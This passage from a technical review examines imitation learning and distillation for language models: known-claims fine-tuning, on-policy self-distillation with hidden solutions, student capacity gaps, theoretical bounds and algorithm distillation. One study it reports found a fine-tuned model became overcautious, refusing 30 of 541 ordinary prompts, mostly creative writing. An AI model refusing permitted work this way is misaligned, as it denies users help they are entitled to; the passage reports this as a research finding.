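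Kaplan and colleagues conclude that behavior cloning isn't the main cause, because both kinds of invented place exposed the model to equally many unknown facts. This is convincing for the errors they counted, which were wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. But the experiment doesn't test Gao's argument, which is about questions the model could never answer.

### Removing what the model cannot recall

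If Gao is right, a model should guess less when its training answers contain only what it knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stick to What You Know*, using 3,468 ordinary prompts with human-written answers. A stronger language model split each answer into separate claims and, for each claim that required knowledge, wrote five questions. The model they intended to train, Qwen3-4B before any fine-tuning, answered every question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two of its questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrote each human-written answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge remained.

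Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each version of the data and asked it for biographies of 500 people.

| | Original answers | Known claims only |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims supported by the evidence | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Supported share of all claims | 36.0% | 56.2% |

These figures imply that the model made half as many true claims, while its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily trained model had made things up. On a more varied set of 500 subjects, the supported share rose from 77% to 84%. The model also became too cautious in places. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

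A second experiment supports Gao's argument more directly. Becker and colleagues prepared three training sets, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals to the same prompts, and varied how many of the claims in the answers the model already knew. When it knew all of them, the trained model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were unknown it refused 13, and when all were unknown it refused 4. The supported share was 52% in the first case and 39% in the other two. So the model learned to refuse often only when the answers it was trained on stayed within its knowledge, probably because answers full of unknown claims teach it to answer even when it doesn't know. The sets also differed in the number of claims per answer, and the test used a single model and dataset.

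Replacing the human answers with the untrained model's own didn't help, because the model had already made things up in those.

### A model that scores its own attempts

A model may be able to follow a worked solution to a problem it can't solve. *On-policy self-distillation* tries to use this difference for training. Robert and Qader (2026) review the method in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. They credit it to a 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues and put the number of works in the field at more than two hundred.

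The method uses one model in two roles. The student is given only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, is given the problem and the worked solution, and scores every token of the attempt. This is on-policy distillation with a teacher that has more information instead of a larger one. Zhao and colleagues used the expert-first divergence and capped each token's contribution.

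Self-distillation needs no second model and gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. According to Robert and Qader, self-distillation matched or beat reinforcement learning on mathematics in the original paper, using one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem where reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000. With the same budget, however, each self-distillation training step took nearly twice as long.

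### Scores that depend on the hidden solution

The student can't fully match a teacher whose scores depend on a solution it can't see, so here too it learns an average. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, proved that the loss that remains is the mutual information

$$I(A;C\mid Z=z),$$

which measures how much the solution $C$ reveals about the teacher's next token $A$ to someone who already has the student's view $z$. Suppose two next steps look equally good to the student, and the solution leads the teacher to give the right one a probability of 0.9. The student's best match is 50% for each, and a loss of 0.37 remains however long it trains.

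The theorem treats the solution as random even after the student has read the problem. In mathematics, though, the problem determines the answer, so a student with unlimited computing power could work it out. The gap is more like the one in Gao's calculator example, where both sides have the same facts but one can do more with them, and it should shrink as the student improves.

Hossain and colleagues measured this by cutting the student's attempts short at various points and letting the model continue with or without the solution. The table shows how often models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights reached the right answer.

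| Original attempt | Model | Without the solution | With the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Qwen3-1.7B | 37% | 77% |
| Failed | Qwen3-4B | 50% | 67% |
| Correct | Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Qwen3-4B | 97% | 99% |

On the smaller model's failed attempts, giving the teacher the solution to a different problem led to a success rate of only 32%, so the improvement came from the content of the right solution. The teacher therefore relies on the hidden solution mainly when the student is failing. About 70% of the training attempts never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. Training also helped larger models less, with the gain falling from 3.05 points for the model with 1.7 billion weights to 0.14 points for one with 8 billion.

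Their alternative, OASIS, has the student make eight attempts at each problem and trains it on the shortest correct one. The teacher sees another of the student's attempts instead of a worked solution. This raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes, but it requires many more attempts and a way to check the answers. It is also unclear whether correct attempts are the best ones to train on. Robert and Qader describe a study by Armandpour and colleagues in which a teacher's feedback helped mainly on failed attempts. Both findings could be right, since the student has the most to learn from feedback on a failed attempt, but that feedback also contains the most that the student can't reproduce.

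### References to a solution nobody gave

In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that student models shown only a problem sometimes wrote phrases such as "the given solution". The students had apparently learned to write like the teacher, as though they could see a solution. Du and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Giving the teacher better information didn't produce better students either. Given eight tries at each of 725 problems, the model solved 76.4% from the problem alone, 95.9% with the full solution and 99.4% with only a plan of the solution. But students trained by teachers with either kind of help scored 56% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with a baseline of 66%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about three problems.

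Du and colleagues then looked at tokens where the teacher's and student's probabilities differed greatly. About 3% of tokens accounted for half of the disagreement between the two models. In a test where the hidden information was a diagram of the solution's steps, they had the teacher continue writing from points of especially strong disagreement. Within 16 tokens, the continuation explicitly mentioned the hidden diagram in 507 cases and showed a recognizable sign of correcting a mistake in 64.

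Their remedy shows the teacher only the steps the student has already reached and those that come directly next. It also gives less weight to feedback when the teacher's continuation is either very predictable or very surprising to the student. The resulting students solved an average of 72.5% of problems within eight tries across four competitions, 6.7 percentage points more than with ordinary self-distillation.

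### The loss of up to 17%

Robert and Qader's review cites losses of up to 17% in "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The figure comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) and is the relative loss for the worst affected of five models. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

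| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

A further comparison shows that giving the teacher the solutions is itself harmful. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher did not have the solutions, but fell from 37.2% to 35.0% when it did.

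Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher who can read the solution discourages the student from reconsidering. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student wrote "but" where the informed teacher gave that word about 300,000 times less probability than the student did. Students of the informed Qwen3-8B used "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9, while students of the uninformed one used it about as often as before. The loss also appeared mainly when the token limit was high. The self-distilled models did at least as well as the originals with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, but fell behind as the limit rose above 30,000.

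Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have proved that this causes the loss, and another study casts doubt on it as a complete explanation. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), three thinking models also lost accuracy, from 53.5% to 50.7% on average, but their answers became 18% longer, while Kaur and colleagues' students gave shorter answers. The two studies used different training lengths and divergences, so self-distillation can apparently damage long reasoning in more than one way.

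### How much the solution contributes

Even when students improve, the teacher's access to the solution may not be the reason. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, checked each step from the teacher's use of the solution to the student's final performance. They started with problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts. Seeing the solution raised the 4-billion-weight teacher's success rate on these problems from 1% to 64%. But in an audit of the improved answers across model sizes, only 45.7% were judged self-contained, and a third closely reproduced the solution. The audit covered the teacher's answers, not the student's. In a similar audit on another dataset, 87.5% were judged self-contained.

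The teacher was also poor at finding mistakes. Even when it had the solution, it flagged only 13% to 26% of partial attempts that contained an error. It could often reach the right answer from a faulty attempt, but it may have done so by solving the problem again rather than finding the error.

The largest improvements came when the teacher used its thinking mode and the student didn't. In that setting, students did better when the teacher had seen only the problem than when it also had the solution, by 15 points for the 4-billion-weight model and 9 for the 8-billion one. Most of what these students gained was therefore an ability the model already had in its thinking mode. Li and colleagues found something similar when they trained students with thinking turned off and tested them with it on. The students averaged 56.2% when the teacher had the solution and 55.4% when it didn't.

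Qiu and Agarwal also report evidence that solutions can help. If teacher and student both use the thinking mode, a teacher without the solution starts out identical to the student, so the student has nothing to learn from it. In this setting, ordinary self-distillation left students 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they started, while Purified OPSD, a variant developed by Shen and colleagues, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above. Purified OPSD computes which tokens a model favors when it is given the solution but not the problem, and discounts that part of the teacher's scores. The student can evidently learn something from the rest.

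### When hidden information is safe

The method has also worked well in other settings. Kaur and colleagues found improvements of about half a point in two models that don't write out long reasoning. Robert and Qader cite a programming test where the teacher saw the error messages from running the student's code. Students trained this way solved 48.8% of the tasks, compared with 41.2% for those trained with reinforcement learning. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) found that the best intermediate hints, such as the name of a suitable strategy, beat the full solution by 1.4 points on a model with 4 billion weights and 1.6 points on one with 8 billion.

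Robert and Qader propose a general rule, borrowed from robotics, that an expert can safely use information hidden from the student if the student could reconstruct it from what it will have when deployed. In one project they cite, an expert program learned to drive with the exact layout of the scene, and a second program learned to copy it using only a camera. This worked because the camera image shows most of the layout. In another, a walking robot learned to estimate the hidden information from its own recent history. The game of Poisoned Doors does not meet this condition, because nothing the learner sees shows which door hides the reward.

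The rule is harder to apply to mathematics. A student could in principle derive any solution from the problem, so the rule has to refer to what the student can derive with its present skill, which is a matter of degree. Applying the rule strictly would also leave little to teach. On attempts the student already gets right, the solution improved the outcome by only 2 to 4 points. The more successful hints go slightly beyond what the student can do alone. For example, Du and colleagues reveal only the next step.

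At least one of the rule's predictions is also doubtful. Robert and Qader rank the bare final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, since the student can't reconstruct it and it teaches no method. But Kaur and colleagues found that showing the answer did less harm than showing the full solution, and *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* found the two within 0.2 points of each other. Robert and Qader acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports their ranking, and they know of no study that compares all these kinds of information on the same models and tests.

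## Students too limited to match their teacher

A student model can be too small to represent its teacher's policy even when both receive the same prompt. Fine-tuning then produces the closest policy the student can represent, which may match the teacher's writing style but get far fewer answers right.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowd workers who didn't know which model was which rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

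Tests with checkable answers gave a different result. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 17% | 20% |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers similar to the test's | 22% | 27% |

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model, before imitation training, also used one 13% of the time. The best-trained copy did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. Training on more of the varied conversations brought little or no improvement in factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, while starting from a larger model helped steadily.

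Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it acquired in pretraining. This fits the last row of the table, since 6,000 examples are unlikely to have contained the answers to the test. But the experiments don't separate the effect of a student being too small from the effect of too little data. The copies trained on roughly a thousandth as much text as pretraining uses, so some of the failure may have been finite-sample error.

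### Copying a reasoning model

Later students copied worked reasoning as well as answers, and some came much closer to matching their teachers. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 692-billion-weight reasoning model, with an 8-billion-weight student trained on its output. Each model attempted the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions 14 times, and the student's accuracy was only 5.5 percentage points lower than the teacher's.

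The two models' writing differed much more than their accuracy. The frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, and the total variation distance between their distributions of answer length was 0.30, so the best possible guess from an answer's length alone would identify which model wrote it 65% of the time. This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 result, in which the copies matched the style but not the ability.

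One plausible reason is that written reasoning breaks a problem into steps, and a small model may manage each step even if it can't give the answer directly. The student also started from a much stronger base model than those of 2023, and the comparison doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

### Do small students need weaker teachers?

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of many sizes on solutions to 7,500 math problems. They compared long solutions, in which the teacher reconsidered its steps, with short ones from another teacher of the same size. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion weights with those from a teacher with 3 billion. The table shows the average score of students from the Qwen2.5 family on five math tests.

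| Student's weights | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion weights did better when trained on short solutions, while larger ones did better with long solutions. Among Llama models, the switch came between 3 and 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues call this pattern the *small-model learnability gap*. The evidence about teacher size is weaker, because the student with 1.5 billion weights lost only 0.8 points by learning from the large teacher, and a single problem on one of the five tests can change the average by half a point.

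A small model already specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap, so size isn't the only cause. Fine-tuning on long solutions or on a large teacher's solutions mainly shifted the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but", so these students too had picked up a writing style. The proposed remedy, Mix Distillation, combined one part long solutions with four parts short ones and raised the score of the student with 3 billion weights to 45.9.

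The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the capacity gap as an established phenomenon, and *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) traces reports of distillation failing with much larger teachers back to 2019. But in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the experiments with the original data and code and found that nobody had compared the students with their own scores before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so comparing teachers largely showed which one did less harm.

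They also objected that the original experiments used only problems both teachers had solved, which discards the extra correct solutions a stronger teacher can supply. They added that some students were larger than their teachers, whereas people usually distill a model to get a smaller one.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers' average accuracy exceeded the students' by more than 30 points. They trained each student on every problem its teacher had solved, and used only students smaller than their teachers. When the teachers differed in size, distillation helped on 11 tasks, and on 8 of these the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students. When the teachers differed in the length of their solutions, the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students on only 2 of 10 tasks. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students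 did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions.

The new results weaken the case that small students need short solutions, which had been the better supported half of the original finding. The gap between large and small teachers still appears in 8 of 11 tasks, and Kajitsuka and colleagues say they don't dispute that it exists. Most of the results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the counts could easily change by a few.

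### Teachers built from the student

If fine-tuning works poorly because the student can't represent its teacher, it should work well when the student can. Zhang and colleagues tested this by improving a model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then using the improved model as the teacher and the original as the student. The two have the same design and differ only in their weights, so the student can represent the teacher exactly.

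| Task | Student | Expert the student can represent | Expert it presumably can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The same model after reinforcement learning | The dataset's own solutions |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | Llama-3.2-3B, after some training on worked reasoning | The same model after reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| DeepScaleR (harder math) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | The same model after reinforcement learning | Not tested |

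In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 8, 3, 2 and 1 can reach 24 with 8 × 3 × (2 − 1).

On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning on the first kind of expert brought the student up to the expert's accuracy. On-policy distillation from the same expert reached no higher accuracy and was no faster. Even on DeepScaleR, where training answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long and errors had many chances to compound, a student trained only on the expert's text did as well as one trained on its own text.

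Fine-tuning on the second kind of expert fell well short, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solves more than 95% of GSM8K. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 2 points, compared with at most half a point for students of the expert they could represent. When Countdown used larger numbers than in training, those students again matched their expert, and the others did much worse.

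The experiment lacks an important comparison between fine-tuning and on-policy distillation for experts the student can't represent. Zhang and colleagues relied instead on other groups' reports that on-policy distillation does better.

Their experts differ in how closely they resemble the student before training, as well as in whether the student can represent them. An expert trained from the student's own starting point will write much like the student. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found that when teacher and student share a base model, the student's text remains familiar to the teacher throughout on-policy distillation, whereas models from different families are far apart before training begins. An expert with the student's design but different pretraining would separate the two factors, because the student could represent it without already resembling it.

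### How copying can fail in a single decision

Zhang and colleagues also proved that offline imitation can fail when there is only one decision, so that nothing can compound. They treat a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. Let $\pi_{\text{best}}$ be the best policy the student can represent and $\pi^\star$ the expert's policy. The result depends on

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^\star(y\mid x)},$$

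which is large if the expert rarely gives an answer that the best student would give often. If the student can represent an optimal expert, $C$ is 1. For any offline method with $n$ demonstrations, there is a problem on which the student's expected shortfall is at least of order

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{n}\right\},$$

even though the expert is always right and the student could be too.

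The proof uses questions with three possible answers. The expert nearly always gives the first answer, which is right but impossible for the student to produce. The student can give only the second or the third. One of these is also right, and the expert gives it with probability $1/C$. Such an expert might be a mathematician who almost always uses a clever shortcut and only once in a thousand times writes out the long method that a student could follow.

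Suppose $C$ is 1,000 and there are 100 demonstrations of each question. The chance that none of a question's demonstrations contains the long method is $0.999^{100}$, or 90%. When that happens, the student has to guess between the question's two possible answers, so it gets about 55% of the questions right. For a 95% chance of seeing the long method, it would need about 3,000 demonstrations per question. This is a worst case, because nothing learned from one question helps with the next. A real student could see the long method used on one problem and apply it to others.

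Interaction removes the difficulty in this example. The student proposes the second answer and asks what probability the expert gives it. The reply, either 0.001 or zero, shows which answer is right.

### When the teacher's scores help

Asking the teacher works in that example because the teacher prefers the right answer among those the student can give, but teachers don't always do so. In Christiano's block-stacking example, the person sometimes knocks the pile over but never stacks slowly. A robot scored on how likely the person would be to do the same thing would therefore score better for knocking the pile over than for stacking the blocks slowly.

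Zhang and colleagues turned this into a condition. They split the score that the expert's probability gives to an answer into three parts:

$$f\big(\pi^\star(y\mid x)\big)=\alpha\,r(x,y)+h(x,y)+b(x).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the score favors right answers. The term $h$ covers everything else the expert prefers, such as brevity. The term $b$ depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Suppose training finds a policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest the student can achieve. Suppose also that $h$ favors no such policy over the student's best policy by more than $\delta$. Then the student's accuracy is below that of its best policy by at most

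$$\frac{\varepsilon+\delta}{\alpha}.$$

If a right answer raises the score by 2 and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.1, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points.

$\delta$ can be small even when the expert cares about more than being right, because the student may be unable to act on the expert's other preferences. For example, an expert may prefer short answers, but if every student policy that solves the problems needs long reasoning, that preference makes little difference to which of those policies scores best.

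In a game like darts, how well a student scores by copying an expert can depend on how the student's aim is limited. Suppose the expert aims two units to the left of the center and two above it, its throws scatter around that point, and any dart in the upper half of the board scores. If a student can aim only along the vertical line through the center, its closest match to the expert is to aim two units up, and it scores with 97.7% of its throws. If it can aim only along the diagonal from lower left to upper right, its closest match is the center, and it scores half the time. Aiming farther up the diagonal would score far more often but match the expert less closely. Because the student's throws scatter as much as the expert's, the KL divergence between them is the same in both directions, and fine-tuning on unlimited demonstrations would lead the student to the same points. The example therefore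 doesn't show when interaction beats demonstrations.

In interactive learning, the bound on the number of queries depends on how often the student's starting model already produces good answers, because the teacher can score only what the student writes. The proof that interaction can beat every offline method also uses a capped version of the expert's score, whereas developers normally use the plain logarithm without a cap.

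The condition helps explain why equally large teachers can differ in usefulness. Zhang and colleagues distilled two teachers, each with 7 billion weights, into the same student. One raised the student's average AIME score from 25.0% to 32.8%, and the other only to 27.1%. Throughout training, their estimate of the bound was lower for the better teacher, but they calculated it from versions of the student saved during training, so they couldn't have used it to choose a teacher beforehand. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result, in which the most accurate of several teachers was the least effective. A teacher's usefulness depended on whether its scores separated the student's correct attempts from the incorrect ones.

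### Better offline training

Attributing on-policy distillation's advantage over fine-tuning to different causes requires knowing how large it is. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, repeated four published comparisons of the two methods. They chose the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for each method, and fine-tuned only on correct teacher answers. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in points.

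| Task | Teacher and student | As published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, code and following instructions | Experts trained from the student's own starting model | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Grade-school math | 7 billion weights to 2 billion | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Household tasks in a text game | 7 billion to 3 billion | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| Math with a programming tool | 8 billion to 4 billion | 6.0 | 0.1 |

In the last three rows, the student is about half the size of its teacher or smaller and probably can't represent it, yet better fine-tuning removed most of the advantage. These results call for caution because Xie and colleagues tuned the methods on the same tests they report in three of the four comparisons. Selecting correct answers also requires someone to check them, so the improved fine-tuning is no longer pure imitation.

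The first row supports Zhang and colleagues. The published fine-tuning used text from unrelated models, and tuning alone raised its score only to 25.1. Switching to correct answers from experts trained from the same starting model as the student raised it to 32.1, although the length of training also changed.

The main study combined several experts, all trained from the student's starting model, into one student. With Qwen3-8B, every method recovered 97% to 99% of the experts' improvement on their own tasks. On-policy distillation used 15 times as much computing time as fine-tuning on one set of tasks and 23 times as much on the other. These ratios exclude the computing time needed to generate the teachers' text. Counting all of it toward a single fine-tuning run would lower them to about 10 and 7.

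Xie and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the earlier experiments by pairing a student of 1.7 billion weights with teachers of 8 billion. The mixed tasks were math, following instructions and database queries, and the interactive ones were household tasks, online shopping and database queries.

| Tasks | Method | Improvement recovered: 1.7-billion teachers | Improvement recovered: 8-billion teachers | Change on other tests: 1.7-billion teachers | Change on other tests: 8-billion teachers |
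|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Fine-tuning | 94.7% | 92.5% | −6.3 | −9.2 |
| Mixed | On-policy distillation | 96.9% | 77.4% | −6.1 | −2.3 |
| Interactive | Fine-tuning | 98.3% | 99.3% | −5.4 | −14.8 |
| Interactive | On-policy distillation | 96.8% | 73.3% | −2.1 | −3.3 |

On the teachers' own tasks, fine-tuning worked better than on-policy distillation when the teachers were larger. One would expect the opposite if interaction helps most when the student can't represent its teacher. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns experts who rarely show an answer the student could learn. Here the student evidently could learn from most of the successful answers, even if it couldn't reproduce the teachers' probabilities. On-policy distillation may also have done worse because a small student seldom writes answers to which a much larger teacher would give high probability.

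On-policy distillation preserved the student's other abilities much better. The extra forgetting after fine-tuning on GSM8K answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is consistent with this. But the comparison covers only one small student and teachers from its own family, so the result may not hold for larger or less similar models.

### How much of the advantage comes from compounding

Compounding errors explain little of on-policy distillation's advantage when the student can represent its teacher, because careful fine-tuning then leaves almost no advantage to explain. This held for long mathematical solutions and for interactive tasks, as the bound proved by Foster and colleagues would suggest. Xie and colleagues derived a related bound, in which the success rates of teacher and student differ by at most

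$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{2}},$$

where $L$ is the expert-first divergence between their complete rollouts. If $L$ is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, whether an answer has a hundred tokens or ten thousand. Teachers that make frequent random slips are an exception, since interaction can help even a student able to represent them.

Much of the published advantage over fine-tuning came from poorly chosen fine-tuning settings or unsuitable text, rather than from compounding errors or unreproducible skill. Unreproducible skill probably explains some of the rest, and the theorem proves that it can create an advantage without any compounding. How much it contributes in practice is uncertain. The experiments with experts the student couldn't represent show that fine-tuning can fall short of such a teacher, but in the one direct comparison with much larger teachers, on-policy distillation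 fell further short than fine-tuning did on the tasks being taught.

The two explanations also overlap. A student that can't represent its teacher keeps making errors however much data it has, and Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the harm from these errors can grow with the horizon. Separating the explanations would require comparing both methods at several answer lengths, with a teacher the student can't represent. If on-policy distillation's lead stayed the same as the answers got longer, compounding would explain little of it.

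## Can a learner copy the expert's ability to learn?

Some experts improve while being recorded. A beginner at a video game plays badly on the first day and well a month later, so a complete copy would have to reproduce the player's learning as well as their skill at any one time. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that no practical imitation method can do this.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines *continual learning* as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability. A language model, for example, remembers nothing from one conversation in the next. Byrnes means something more demanding than remembering, in which a learner acquires new ways of understanding things, builds on them, and works out things nobody has shown it. His examples are AlphaZero, a program that rose from random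 play to expert level by playing against itself, and a person who has spent 20 years in a new career.

### The argument

Byrnes's reasoning has four steps:

1. Some experts change enormously over a long period of learning, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. A trained imitator has fixed weights. In use, only its activations change, which are the temporary numbers it computes from its input.
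3. To keep improving as the expert does, the imitator would have to reproduce in its activations what the expert's learning algorithm does to the expert's weights over millions of steps.
4. No practical imitator can do that.

The only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is therefore to run them and update real weights. Anyone who does this is using the same kind of learning algorithm as the expert and is no longer imitating.

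His main example is a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to play Atari games by estimating the future score $Q_w(s,a)$ that each action will lead to. In its simplest form, it adjusts its weights $w$ after every move:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\eta\,\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_w(s',a')-Q_w(s,a)\Big]\,\nabla_w Q_w(s,a).$$

The bracket compares the old estimate with a better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is the points just earned, $r$, plus the estimate for the next state $s'$, discounted slightly by $\gamma$. The last factor gives the direction to change each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

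Suppose a deep Q-network learns Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, by starting with random weights and updating them a million times. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then learns to predict every move in the record of that training, after which its weights are frozen. If both play another 10 million moves, the deep Q-network may discover strategies that aren't in the record. Byrnes expects that the transformer won't, even if its input can hold all 10 million moves.

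An ideal imitator using Solomonoff induction would succeed. This theoretical method, which needs unlimited computing power, considers every possible program, favors shorter ones, and discards those whose predictions fail. The problem is realizable for this imitator because one of the programs is the deep Q-network together with its update rule. The imitator would eventually find that program and improve exactly as the network does. The transformer can only converge to the closest match among the functions its layers can compute, so if Byrnes is right, the problem is badly misspecified for it.

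The fourth step is a judgment about what is practical, and Byrnes doesn't prove it. Several critics replied that an imitator wouldn't need the expert's exact algorithm, since any rough approximation that kept improving would do. They suggested ways a model with fixed weights might achieve this.

### Serial steps and written notes

A language model can pick up a new pattern from examples in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Byrnes accepts evidence that this can imitate a few weight updates, but he doubts it can imitate millions, because a transformer can do only a limited number of operations in sequence.

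Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed for this token and the earlier ones. One critic of Byrnes's framing suggested that his argument would be stronger if it rested on this limit, because a transformer with $D$ layers can carry out at most about $D$ steps of gradient descent in one pass, however long its input. At one step per layer, a model with 100 layers could make about 100 updates, which is 10,000 times fewer than a million.

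But each token a language model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a model that writes for long enough can carry out any number of steps in sequence. It could work out an idea in its upper layers, write down a clear explanation, and use the explanation from then on. It could also leave itself notes about where to look when a similar bug comes up.

Byrnes replies that notes are only more text, which the model has to interpret "with fresh eyes" on every pass, using the same weights and the same number of layers. If it couldn't understand the textbook in one pass, he argues, it won't understand its own notes on the textbook either.

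This reply is a little too strong. The model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the middle layers can use what the layers below them computed for a passage thousands of tokens back. But the upper layers can pass their results to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits. Writing out a million weights of 16 bits each would take nearly a million tokens, and doing so after each of a million updates would take about a trillion.

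Written notes therefore can't exactly reproduce the deep Q-network's learning. Whether they can support useful learning depends on how far knowledge can be condensed. "Aim for the gap behind the bricks" takes a few tokens and may replace thousands of updates, whereas the feel for timing that a player develops over months may have no short description. Critics add that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own lower layers and to try another explanation when one doesn't help.

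Other designs could carry more information between steps. A recurrent network passes a list of numbers from each step to the next, and with a billion of them it could in principle store and update a second network. Byrnes concedes this but doubts that any training method would find such a solution, or that it would run on a practical amount of compute. He also applies his conclusion to fixed-weight models trained by reinforcement learning, so his objection is to frozen weights, which imitation is one of several ways to produce.

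A developer could instead keep updating the weights, for example by regularly fine-tuning a model on its own best work. Byrnes counts that as a real learning algorithm, so this argument doesn't apply to it, but he separately predicts that a closed group of language models couldn't use it to give themselves new concepts. Some of his critics expect modest versions of this method to be enough.

### Algorithm distillation

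Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to copy learning directly. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many related tasks and saved each complete *learning history*, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones. They then used behavior cloning to train a transformer on these histories, so that it predicted each action from the current observation and the earlier observations, actions and rewards. Its input covered only a recent stretch of the history, but one long enough to include more than one attempt. Because the actions improve from one attempt to the next, the transformer has to predict that improvement to predict the actions well.

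In Dark Room, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has 20 moves per attempt to reach a goal square it can't see, where it gets a reward. On new tasks, the frozen transformer began poorly and became nearly optimal over repeated attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play did not improve in this way. The method also worked in a three-dimensional maze seen through camera images, and it needed less experience than the original algorithm, though the original's final performance was slightly better.

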